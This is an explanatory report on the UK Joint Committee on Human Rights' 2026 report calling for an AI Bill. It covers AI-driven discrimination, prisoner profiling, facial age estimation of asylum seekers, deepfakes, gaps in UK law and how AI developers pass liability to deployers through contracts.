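# The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' 2026 call for an AI law

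## What is the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and how did it come to write this report?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The Committee, which consists of six MPs and six members of the House of Lords, had spent more than a year asking whether British law protects human rights when businesses and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI). It concluded that the law falls well short, and called on the government to introduce an AI Bill, a proposed law specifically about AI, and to set up a new regulator. The government has not introduced such a bill.

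### A committee of both Houses

The Joint Committee on Human Rights is a select committee, a group of parliamentarians who investigate a subject and report on it to Parliament. It can question witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and require people to submit written evidence and documents. It cannot make law or oblige ministers to accept its recommendations, and any new Act it proposes would have to pass both Houses. The government has two months to respond to a report of this kind, and it had published no reply when that period ended on 14 November 2026. The Committee also cannot consider individual cases, so a person who believes that a computer wrongly stopped their benefits cannot take the complaint to it.

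The Commons and the Lords each have their own select committees, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights has members from both. Besides holding inquiries, it checks every government bill for compatibility with human rights, according to its page on Parliament's website, *Human Rights (Joint Committee)*. Bills normally have to pass both Houses, so a joint committee suits human rights. At least two members from each House must be present for formal business. The Committee's reports go to both Houses, so this one has two numbers, HC 160 for the Commons and HL Paper 56 for the Lords.

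When the Committee published the report, six of its twelve members were Labour, three were Conservative and two were Liberal Democrat. The twelfth, Lord Alton of Liverpool, is a crossbencher, a peer who sits outside the parties. Labour, the party in government, therefore had half the seats but no majority. MPs elect the members of most Commons select committees, but the members of this one are appointed, as the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne (2025) pointed out in *JHRC, ECHR Article 3, and a load of guff*. Swayne guessed that the Opposition's chief whip, who manages the party's MPs, had picked him either to make a nuisance of himself or to bring some common sense. The membership changed during the inquiry, and seven of the eleven members who attended the first hearing were still on the Committee at publication.

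### The rights in question

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce most of the treaty's rights in UK courts. The rights the Act covers are called Convention rights, and they include respect for private and family life (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 10) and protection from discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights (Article 14). Section 6 of the Act makes it unlawful for a public authority, such as a council or a police force, to act incompatibly with a Convention right. A private company has the same duty while it performs a public function, such as running a prison. The Act affects other companies mostly indirectly. Courts must interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible, even in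 a dispute between two private parties. The Convention can also require a state to protect people from one another, which the UK does through laws including those on discrimination and data protection.

If a council's software singles out benefit claimants for investigation in a discriminatory way, a claimant can take the council to court under the Act. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software has no such claim against the employer and must find another law that applies. This difference matters a great deal for AI because, as Ravi Naik, legal director of the law firm AWO, told the Committee at its first hearing, private companies rather than public authorities dominate the creation and deployment of the technology. Naik then asked what human rights against private actors would mean (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025), a question that runs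 through the rest of the inquiry.

The Committee concentrated on equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy. These do not all have the same legal standing. Data protection is a right in itself under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but, as Naik noted, the Charter is not part of UK law. Article 13 of the Convention contains a right to an effective remedy. The Human Rights Act leaves Article 13 out of its list of Convention rights, but has separate provisions that allow a court to grant a remedy.

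### Models, systems and the people behind them

A supermarket chain might use software to sort job applications. A technology company trains a foundation model, which is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of data and can be used for many tasks and in many products. A second firm builds a recruitment product around that model, with a page for uploading CVs, instructions for scoring them and a screen that shows a manager the applicants in order. The supermarket buys the product and uses it.

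The *model* here is the trained statistical core of the *system*, which is the whole working product that the manager uses. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, an algorithm produces a model by finding patterns in existing data, and the model can then make predictions or generate other outputs from new data. The technology company and the recruitment firm are both *developers*, meaning those who design, train or substantially change a model or system. The supermarket is the *deployer*, the business or public body that uses a system on or for people. The applicant is neither a developer nor a deployer, and may never learn that software was involved.

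The *AI lifecycle* covers design, training, release, use and later monitoring. If the software keeps placing applicants from one ethnic group near the bottom, the cause could lie at almost any of these stages. The CVs in the training data may reflect past discrimination, or the recruitment firm may have chosen a poor measure of a good applicant. A manager may also be treating the ranking as final without reading the applications. David Leslie, a professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, told the first hearing that people decide even the target variable, the quantity that a system learns to predict, as well as the tests and measures of performance. Leslie wanted those decisions open to scrutiny from the start of the design, which goes further than asking how the finished technology works.

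The Committee distinguishes generative AI systems, which are built on foundation models, from task-specific systems, which are each built for one job. It also describes AI agents, which are software that can make decisions and pursue set objectives alone or together. The line between AI and ordinary software is harder to draw. Naik told members that there is no agreed definition of AI and that UK legislation already contains several inconsistent ones. He gave an example from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of software that reads printed characters, which people once considered textbook AI but no longer do. Anyone drafting an AI Bill would have to choose a definition that still works as the technology changes.

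### From the first hearing to publication

In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, an article for the trade news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) traces the Committee's central demand to the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for legislation. The government said then that it would seek to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models. At the Committee's first hearing, on 2 July 2025, Alton explained that the inquiry would inform any legislation the government planned to introduce.

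Alton also read out draft terms of reference. They covered AI's benefits and harms for human rights, the protection existing UK law gives, and the government's plan to spread the use of AI. Members would compare the UK's approach with those of other jurisdictions, such as the EU, ask what a future law would need, and consider how far to treat public and private bodies differently. The terms also covered the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the UK has signed but not ratified. Some members had recently been to Strasbourg to discuss these subjects with people at the Council of Europe.

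The Committee formally launched the inquiry on 25 July 2025, three weeks after that hearing, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *News in Brief*. Several other committees had worked on AI or were doing so, including the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and a Lords committee on AI in weapons. The Joint Committee added its own inquiry because AI is a general-purpose technology and human rights are relevant to every field in which people use it.

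The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2025, and the Committee received over 70 submissions. It also held ten oral evidence sessions, with witnesses including academics, researchers, campaigners and lawyers. The hearing on 17 December 2025 dealt with liability and accountability, and its first panel came from the legal and justice sector. The 2026 hearings turned to companies and the state, and the Committee's inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists their witnesses. On 14 January members questioned James Drayson, chief executive of Locai Labs, Kay Firth-Butterfield of Good Tech Advisory and Iulian Serban of LawZero. Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, appeared a week later. On 4 February the Committee heard from three regulators: Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees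 data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The last hearings, on 25 February, were with Meta, Microsoft and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI.

Karen Yeung was the Committee's special adviser throughout. She is a professor at the University of Birmingham who works across law, ethics and computer science.

The witnesses were a broad group that included the companies and the minister whose conduct was in question. Their testimony can establish that a kind of harm occurs and show how the law deals with it. But because they chose or agreed to give evidence, the number of submissions doesn't measure how often the harm happens.

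More than six months passed between the final hearing and the report's publication. In that time, a new Prime Minister took office, and on 20 July 2026 Narayan became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence with a right to attend Cabinet. The Committee was encouraged by this, and reasoned that its evidence remained useful because the same person had kept the AI portfolio. It also acknowledged that many high-profile developments in AI had occurred since it stopped taking evidence, and that it might return to the subject.

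Two people appear in the record as chair. The Committee elected Alton in 2024, and UK Parliament's *David Alton* page dates his time as chair from 4 December of that year. He chaired the hearings, including the last one with Narayan. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, had sat on the Committee since November 2024 and took part in the inquiry as an ordinary member. The published report's membership list named Sobel as chair, and he spoke for the Committee in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). But Alton presided on 9 September 2026, when the Committee agreed the text. Rijo reports that ten members attended that meeting and that the Committee instructed Sobel to present the report to the Commons.

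A select committee can adopt a report by majority, so the Committee's cross-party membership does not by itself show that every member supported every proposal. The formal minutes, which the Committee printed at the back of the report, record any votes.

### What the report contains

The report has 233 numbered paragraphs in five chapters. The first chapter explains what AI is, the second sets out the human rights at risk, and the third describes current law and the government's position. The fourth covers the problems with existing protections in the order of an AI system's lifecycle, from before deployment, through use, to oversight afterwards. The fifth contains the Committee's proposals.

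The report ends with 59 numbered findings, which by Rijo's count are 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations. The conclusions state what the Committee believes the evidence shows. A government reply would have to take a position on the recommendations, because they ask the government to do something.

Together they outline a law but do not draft its clauses. The AI Bill would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and require approval in advance for others that pose a high risk. Developers and deployers would have to carry out due diligence, which means looking for risks and preventing them before harm occurs, and be open about their use of AI. The Committee also wants stronger rules on automated decision-making, where decisions about people are made without meaningful human involvement, and a single independent regulator with statutory powers. The Bill would also give full effect to the Framework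 Convention.

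## What harms to human rights did the Committee find?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that AI presents "novel and serious human rights risks". It focused on equality, privacy and remedies, and considered the risks especially acute for groups that already face disadvantage, such as Black and Minority Ethnic people. Its examples include the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and cameras that scan people's faces in public without their consent. A witness also cited the Home Office's plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages from photographs. The evidence for these harms varies widely. For example, researchers have counted deepfakes, but the Home Office has not started using the age estimates, so they have not yet affected any asylum claims.

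### How AI systems discriminate

To predict who will reoffend, police forces use records of arrests and convictions, which depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on who offends. If officers have stopped Black people more often, a model trained on those records will tend to give higher risk scores to people who resemble those already stopped. Officers who act on the scores then produce more records of the same kind. Javier Ruiz Diaz, who leads Amnesty International UK's work on technology and human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that predictive policing builds the bias of racist policing into an automated system. He thought better data would be hard to get because the police would first have to change how they work.

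Removing ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because other details, called *proxy variables*, can stand in for it. A postcode, for instance, can indicate a person's likely ethnicity or income. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity that gave written evidence to the inquiry, warned that leaving out characteristics such as race or religion can even increase the risk of unequal outcomes. It also said that proxies make those outcomes harder for staff to investigate.

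Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Committee about HART, a tool developed by Durham Constabulary. It scored suspects' risk of reoffending before officers decided whether to prosecute them or offer them a rehabilitation programme. Big Brother Watch found that postcode carried significant weight in the score, so where a suspect lived could affect the decision. Carlo gave no figures on how outcomes differed between ethnic groups.

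A system can also fail people because its training data includes too few people like them. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about Jess Smith, a Paralympian born without part of one arm. An AI image tool could not enhance pictures of her without adding the missing part of her arm, and the company responsible offered little help when she contacted it. More varied training data would probably help in a case like this. It would help less with police records, because a balanced dataset leaves the underlying inequality in place, as tèmítópé lasade-anderson told members. She is the executive director of Glitch, a charity that campaigns against technology that discriminates against Black women.

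Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, told the Committee that a large language model's tendency to discriminate spreads into every product built on it. The businesses that deploy those products cannot audit the model for bias and may not have the technical knowledge to understand it.

### Prisoners' security categories

Prisons in England and Wales give each prisoner a security category, which affects the level of physical security and how the prisoner progresses through the sentence. The Committee's summary does not name the tool behind its statement that profiling disproportionately affects Black and Minority Ethnic prisoners. The Prison Reform Trust described three tools to the inquiry:

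- The Digital Categorisation Service recommends a prisoner's initial category, which a member of staff can confirm or override.
- The Violence in Prisons Estimator predicts how many violent incidents a prisoner may be involved in over the next year, using age, time in custody and past incidents. It supports about 50,000 categorisation and 83,000 recategorisation decisions a year.
- The Offender Assessment System (OASys) combines staff judgement with several scores, including one for the likelihood of proven reoffending.

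There is good evidence that Black, Asian and minority ethnic men and Muslim men are over-represented in prison, and more so in the higher security categories. In 2019, the Ministry of Justice and the prison service published an equality analysis of whether the Digital Categorisation Service made this worse. They found a small increase in the disparity. After they accounted for factors such as the location of the pilot prisons, the tool did not appear to be the cause, but it did not reduce the disparity either.

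This finding does not show that the tool is unbiased, because if staff were already placing Muslim prisoners in higher categories without good reason, software that exactly reproduced their decisions would cause no increase. The Prison Reform Trust suspected that the bias might enter earlier, through intelligence reports that prisoners cannot effectively challenge when the reports are about them. It also noted that the Ministry says it has checked the violence estimator for bias but has not published the analysis.

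Inaccurate information can also stay in a prisoner's records for years. The Trust, which runs an advice service for prisoners, knew of staff copying inaccurate details from one OASys report to the next, making the original error hard to trace. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* quotes Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, as saying structural racism "may be coded into" the system's scores. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that practitioners verify the information and follow detailed scoring guidance.

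Measurements therefore show a disparity between prisoners, but the claim that software causes it is still an allegation. Much of this software automates statistical methods that prisons have used for years, so the case provides little evidence about newer generative AI.

### Estimating asylum seekers' ages

When a young person arrives in the UK without documents and claims to be a child, immigration officers have to decide whether to believe them. Officers must treat the person as a child unless two of them independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. The Home Office wants to add an age estimate from software that analyses a photograph of the person's face. As of May 2026, the immigration system was not using such tools, according to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026). The department plans to test them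 through 2026 and introduce them at the border in 2027.

Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that a child wrongly classified as an adult at this stage goes into adult accommodation and may face detention. The child also loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview. The decision usually comes before the young person has seen a lawyer, and there is no right of appeal, only judicial review.

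Sarah Kiden, a research fellow at the University of Southampton, raised the plan with the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. Kiden warned that trauma can change how a person ages, and that software may misjudge people from regions its training data does not cover well. Test results published since then support the concern about uneven accuracy, but they don't show whether trauma is a cause.

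The accuracy of age estimation is usually measured by the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age regardless of direction. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) puts this error at around 2.5 years for people near the boundary between 16 and 18, with higher error rates for female faces. An overestimate of that size would put a 16-year-old's estimated age above 18. The mean absolute error is 4.6 years for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Home Office data cited in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data*.

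Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained an internal Home Office evaluation. Its analysis found that the system classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults from images of the lower quality typical at borders, Jha reports. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan, citing the poorer results for Africans.

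The government's case also rests on protecting children. The Home Office argues that adults sometimes claim to be children, and that a child can look like an adult. Winson reports in *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology* that officials assessed the ages of more than 6,400 people at the border in the year to March 2026 and found 43% of them to be adults. The Home Office says it will not rely on the software for a definitive decision. The harm the software does will depend on how far officers defer to it, and laboratory tests of accuracy cannot measure that.

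### Privacy, data protection and surveillance at work

Alex Pirlot de Corbion, director of strategy at Privacy International, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a privacy problem can begin long before anyone uses an AI system. A company collects data, perhaps for a purpose the data's owners never expected. Clearview AI, for example, copied people's photographs from social media and sold police forces a service for searching them. The company or its customers then analyse the data, and someone uses the result to make a decision. People who posted photographs have no obvious way of knowing that any of this has happened.

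AI can also reveal facts that nobody disclosed. Ruiz Diaz gave the example of a language model working out where a photograph was taken, which could expose someone who had reported human rights abuses anonymously. Pirlot de Corbion added that a system can infer personal information even from data that is not personal. Consenting to each piece of data they hand over therefore gives people limited protection, because they cannot foresee what a company might infer from it.

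David Leslie, the Queen Mary professor, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that employers can use technology to assess how attentive and enthusiastic their staff are. He worried that constant monitoring might discourage people from expressing themselves freely. Pirlot de Corbion had worked with unions on the gig economy, in which people find jobs through apps. She said gig companies use algorithms and data about workers to rate them, set their pay and decide whether to offer them work.

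This differs considerably from the Committee's example of software flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Neither panel that gave evidence on 29 October 2025 said how many workers had been wrongly disciplined. The TUC, a union federation, said in *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, prepared for an earlier Committee inquiry, that more workers were reporting surveillance. Those reports do not show how often monitoring leads to an unfair penalty. The TUC (2026) has since listed opaque algorithms among the risks to workers and complained that employers routinely exclude staff from decisions about introducing AI.

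BBC's *AI at work* quotes the TUC's warning that human decision-making is sometimes "largely illusory", with a manager involved only formally in deciding what to do with the software's output. This weakens a defence employers may offer, that a manager makes the final decision. The harm to workers is plausible, and witnesses described practices that could cause it, but this evidence does not show its extent.

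### Sexualised deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI. Some apps can turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude image. A user can share the image online, or threaten to share it in order to control her.

In October 2025 lasade-anderson cited 2024 research by the advocacy group #MyImageMyChoice to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The research found that 98% of deepfakes online in the previous year were sexually explicit and that 99% depicted women. She also cited a 17,000% increase in new deepfake images between 2019 and 2023, which would mean about 171 times as many. Witnesses had not had the chance to correct the transcript, so the 17,000% figure should be checked against the original research.

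The percentages show what people mostly use deepfakes for and whom they target, but not how many women in the UK are victims. lasade-anderson also argued that the abuse draws on racial stereotypes and is particularly severe for Black women, though she gave no figures.

She cited research by the law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, who found that victims suffered mental and physical illness and a loss of dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy. She argued that the abuse breaches both Article 8 of the Convention and Article 3, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment. Case law directly supports the Article 8 argument, since the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Volodina v Russia* (2021) that online violence, including image-based sexual abuse, could violate that article.

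Of the Committee's examples, fake nude images made with apps show the clearest link between AI and harm, because the images would usually not exist without the apps. In the prison case, it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of the staff and records. With fake images, the wrongdoer is often a private individual, so the human rights question is whether the state has done enough to protect the victim.

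### Why victims struggle to get a remedy

Rijo notes that people may never find out that AI played a part in a decision, which makes it nearly impossible to complain or obtain compensation. Someone who does find out still has to learn how the system reached its result, show that the result was wrong or discriminatory, and work out whether the developer or the deployer is responsible.

Part of the difficulty is secrecy. A company may refuse to disclose how a product works by citing commercial confidentiality, and Pirlot de Corbion told the Committee that freedom of information requests had failed to produce details of government systems. The difficulty is also technical. People call AI a "black box" because a foundation model can contain billions of numerical settings, and no single one corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. Fong contrasted such models with a machine that interprets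 heart tracings. A doctor learns how that machine works and remains responsible for the diagnosis, but Fong was uncertain how to assign responsibility when a doctor relies on an algorithm that nobody can explain.

Carlo's example of opacity was the case of Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant. According to Carlo, a scoring system determined whether patients were offered a liver, with no human oversight of the score and no appeals process. Meredith and her family discovered through their own research that the system was in use and that her age counted against her. When they considered different values for other data, the outcome stayed the same. Carlo's account of how the score worked is an allegation. It describes a lack of information from the health service and of a way to challenge the result, rather than a technical black box, since the family eventually identified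 the factor that mattered.

Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Ada Lovelace Institute had commissioned the law firm AWO to examine whether people could use data protection and human rights law against harm from AI. AWO concluded that these legal mechanisms would not work in most cases for most people. Claims are expensive and unlikely to succeed. AWO assessed the law and did not follow real claimants, but its conclusion agrees with the individual stories that members heard. Fong described a chatbot that falsely said a Norwegian man had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The company did little when he protested, and he had to take legal action without knowing whether it would succeed.

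*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination, so that an organisation would have to show that its system had not discriminated. This makes some sense when only the organisation has access to the system.

### Are scale and speed what make AI different?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that because AI is so widely used and works so fast, harm can occur "at a huge scale and very quickly". If the violence estimator misled prison staff in only 1% of the 133,000 decisions it supports each year, that would affect 1,330 decisions a year.

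Carlo told the Committee that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews. But she then said that a significant proportion of those flagged were flagged wrongly, so it is unclear whether 200,000 was the number of errors or of everyone flagged. She also cited the formula used for A-level grades in 2020, when around 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected. The formula was an example of automated decision-making, which Carlo acknowledged she was including alongside AI.

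Human officers can cause large-scale harm without AI or any other automation, as their mistakes in immigration age assessments show. According to Jha, a report by three charities found that immigration officials had wrongly assessed more than 1,300 children as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. Inspectors later looked at a sample of official decisions that included 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose cases local authorities had since decided. The local authorities found that 22 of them were children. Judging whether age estimation software would make things worse would require comparing officers who use it with officers who do not.

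The Post Office scandal is an even harder test for the Committee's argument because Horizon was conventional accounting software with no machine learning. It showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters. The errors reached branches across the country because they all used the same system, and sub-postmasters could not easily disprove them because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the technical evidence. Horizon had the scale and opacity that worry the Committee, and many victims took about two decades to clear their names. The A-level grades also came from a conventional formula, but the government abandoned them within days. They affected a whole year group at once, and families and schools could see immediately that something was wrong.

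An AI system can give wrong answers even when it works as designed, whereas Horizon's shortfalls came from faults that engineers could find and fix. Ruiz Diaz told the Committee that AI systems deal in probabilities, so their operators accept in advance that some people will be wrongly identified. Making a system stricter to reduce false alarms usually causes it to miss more real cases. But a person whose benefits are stopped hears a definite accusation and isn't told that it rests on a probability.

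Many unrelated organisations can also build on the same foundation model. A job applicant rejected by one manager may succeed with another whose prejudices are different, but may fail everywhere if employers all use recruitment products based on one biased model. Deepfakes can cause widespread harm because the tools for making them are widely available. Birtwistle pointed out that anyone can now open an account and make a convincing fake, which used to take the resources of a large company or a state.

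These differences affect which remedies would work. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the Home Office's policy on initial age decisions, holding that people should challenge wrong decisions individually rather than challenge the whole policy. That is reasonable when mistakes are scattered among officers. It would work much less well if software repeatedly overestimated the ages of girls from one region, because each girl would have to bring her own case about the same fault. But a fault in one shared system can be easier to correct than the habits of thousands of officials, provided that someone measures the results and has the power to act on them.

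### Benefits to rights

The Committee accepted that AI can bring "real human rights benefits", and Alex Sobel said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights press release that these include improving how human rights are protected. At the October 2025 hearing, Sobel repeatedly asked witnesses for examples of AI protecting rights or promoting equality, which they found difficult to give. Sobel suggested that AI might help disabled people overcome barriers. Kiden preferred to ask whether AI would infringe rights and turned to problems with age assessments. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, Fong thought a beneficial use must be possible but could not think of one on the spot.

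Members and witnesses did mention some benefits elsewhere. Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, a Labour peer then on the Committee, described how AI could help doctors diagnose rare diseases. Ruiz Diaz said that the model that exposes an anonymous informant by working out where a photograph was taken might also establish where an abuse took place. Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, a Conservative member, suggested that accurate technology could be less biased than police officers acting on instinct. Carlo agreed that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition had become much more accurate, but she objected to mass surveillance even when it works.

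The Prison Reform Trust described the most specific benefits, despite its concerns about bias. It said that the Digital Categorisation Service makes staff more likely to apply the same criteria to every prisoner, and that digital records allow closer monitoring of the results. Carefully chosen AI tools could also free prison officers from paperwork and give them more time with prisoners, which the Trust believed would help make prisons safer.

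## Why does the Committee think existing UK law is not enough?

Many UK laws can already apply to AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Most duties fall on the business or public body that uses a system, even when the developer's design is at fault. Regulators usually act only after a system is released, and people who are harmed may be unable to prove who caused it. The government says the law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. That is largely true, so the dispute is mostly about whether holding someone responsible after the harm is enough.

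### The laws that already apply

A rejected job applicant's most direct claim is under the Equality Act 2010. The Act prohibits employers, service providers and others from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race and disability. It covers indirect discrimination, which occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. An employer whose software marks women down can therefore break the law without meaning to. Under the Act, once the applicant shows facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer has to disprove it.

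Public bodies must also comply with the *public sector equality duty*, which requires them to consider how their work affects discrimination and equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. Existing law worked in that case, but it made the police responsible for a check that the manufacturer was in a much better position to carry out.

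The Human Rights Act protects privacy and freedom of expression, but mainly against public authorities, and claimants usually have to sue within a year.

The UK GDPR, the main law on the use of personal data, applies to private companies and public bodies. An organisation needs a lawful reason to use someone's data and must use it fairly and openly. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must assess that risk before it starts. People can ask for a copy of their data and complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can impose fines or order an organisation to stop. These rules also apply to a developer that trains a model on personal data. Parliament relaxed the law's rules on automated decision-making in 2025.

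Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that people's right to know about an algorithm depends on the type of data it uses. She added that data protection law does not cover proxy data, which can be just as discriminatory. Her second claim is too broad, because a postcode attached to a named person is personal data and is therefore covered. But the law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity or health, and a postcode does not normally get this protection, even when it stands in for ethnicity.

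The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for physical injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied over the internet. It also offers no compensation for discrimination or loss of privacy. A negligence claim is more flexible, but the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and caused the harm. Courts rarely award damages for negligence when the claimant is a stranger to the defendant and has suffered only financial loss.

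The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms and search services to deal with illegal content and protect children, including from material made with AI. Ofcom enforces the Act but has little power over legal content that harms adults. An Ofcom witness said in evidence, reported by Computer Weekly, that Parliament chose this limit deliberately.

Some sectors, such as health, have stricter rules. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The manufacturer must meet safety requirements before selling it, and an outside body has to check the riskier devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can take unsafe devices off the market. These rules are close to what the Committee wants for other high-risk AI, but they depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so they usually do not cover a general chatbot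 that a patient asks about a lump. The government is also reconsidering the rules for health, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a new framework four days before the Committee's report.

### Duties that begin when someone uses the system

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing laws mostly apply when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on the system's users rather than its designers.

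Suppose a recruitment firm trains its software on the records of a company that mostly hired men, and the software learns to give women lower scores. A supermarket buys the software and uses it to reject a well-qualified woman. She can take the supermarket to an employment tribunal. If she claims against the recruitment firm, it will reply that it was not her prospective employer. The Equality Act makes it unlawful to *knowingly* help someone discriminate, but a firm that never tested its software for bias can say it did not know. Unless she can show that the firm was acting as the supermarket's agent, her claim against it will probably fail. A claim against the company that trained the underlying foundation model would be even harder.

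She may still win compensation from the supermarket. But winning would not oblige the recruitment firm to correct the software, and other employers could go on using it. Each of them would be responsible for finding a fault that the firm could have found once for all of them.

Developers also make choices about fairness that their customers may never see. Hooper told members that a designer can program a system for individual fairness or group fairness, but very rarely both. In recruitment, individual fairness might mean giving the same score to two people with the same qualifications, while group fairness might mean shortlisting men and women at the same rate. The two can conflict if one group has had fewer chances to gain the qualifications. The Equality Act does not require the developer to explain its choice to the supermarket, which will have to defend the results.

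Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, compared AI to knives in her evidence to the Committee. The law bans the manufacture of certain knives, restricts who can buy others, and punishes people who carry them without good reason or use them to threaten someone. Parliament can therefore give different duties to manufacturers, sellers and users of the same thing. The comparison works less well for a foundation model, because its developer may not know what other firms will build with it. The argument for imposing duties at the design stage is stronger for a recruitment firm, which knows what its product is for.

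### No general power to stop a release

The Committee found that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, told Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, that three regulators had appeared before the Committee and that none could say of a new AI product, "This product should not be used".

An employee of the recruitment firm might contact the Equality and Human Rights Commission a month before the software goes on sale, with test results that show the bias against women. The commission can ask a court for an injunction against someone it thinks is likely to discriminate, but here that would be an employer, and no employer has bought the software yet. No applicant can sue either, because nobody has been turned down for a job. The commission could warn the firm and its potential customers,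 but it has no power of its own to test the product or delay the launch.

The ICO is in a stronger position. An organisation that cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk to people's data must consult it before going ahead, and the ICO can forbid the processing. But this depends on the organisation recognising the risk in its own assessment, so the ICO may look at a product only after people have started using it. Snap released its My AI chatbot in the UK in early 2023, and the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice that October over the company's assessment of the privacy risks. The chatbot remained available throughout the case, which the ICO closed in May 2024, satisfied with Snap's revised assessment.

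When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system, Narayan cited the conditions that organisations must meet before they automate decisions about people. He called this "a pre-emptive requirement". But each organisation decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and no official has to approve the system first. In other areas, he said, regulators mostly assess compliance after release.

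Chakrabarti compared this with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan replied that AI is more like the internet, a general-purpose technology. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release with their developers' cooperation. He told the Committee that AISI's access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world, and he saw no sign that giving AISI a basis in law would improve that access.

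With good access, AISI can find problems and help a developer fix them, but it has no statutory powers, so it cannot insist on a test or stop a release. It also concentrates on the most advanced models and on national security, so it would be unlikely to examine recruitment software or a council's benefit-fraud tool.

A second parliamentary committee has since reached a similar conclusion about the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in UK protection, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, require safety evidence before their release, and stop them.

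### How developers pass liability to deployers

The Committee says technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources. The companies do this mainly through contracts, which the Society for Computers and Law article *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes as the main and often the only basis for allocating liability between companies in the AI supply chain.

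Three kinds of contract term matter most. A *warranty* is a promise about the product, for example that the developer has tested it for bias. A *limitation clause* caps what one side can recover from the other. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses if a third party makes a claim.

Suppose the recruitment firm charges the supermarket £20,000 a year. Its standard terms contain no warranty about bias and limit its liability to one year's fee. Ten women win £15,000 each from the supermarket, which then tries to recover the £150,000 from the firm. Even if the supermarket proves that the firm broke the contract, it can recover no more than £20,000 as long as the limit is valid. If the supermarket had also agreed to indemnify the firm, a woman who managed to win against the firm directly would be paid, but the firm could recover the money from the supermarket.

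The women never agreed to the contract, so it does not take away their rights. They can still sue the supermarket, which cannot use its terms with the recruitment firm as a defence. But a deployer may be a small business that cannot pay. The recruitment firm also has less financial reason to look for bias when its customers bear nearly all the cost.

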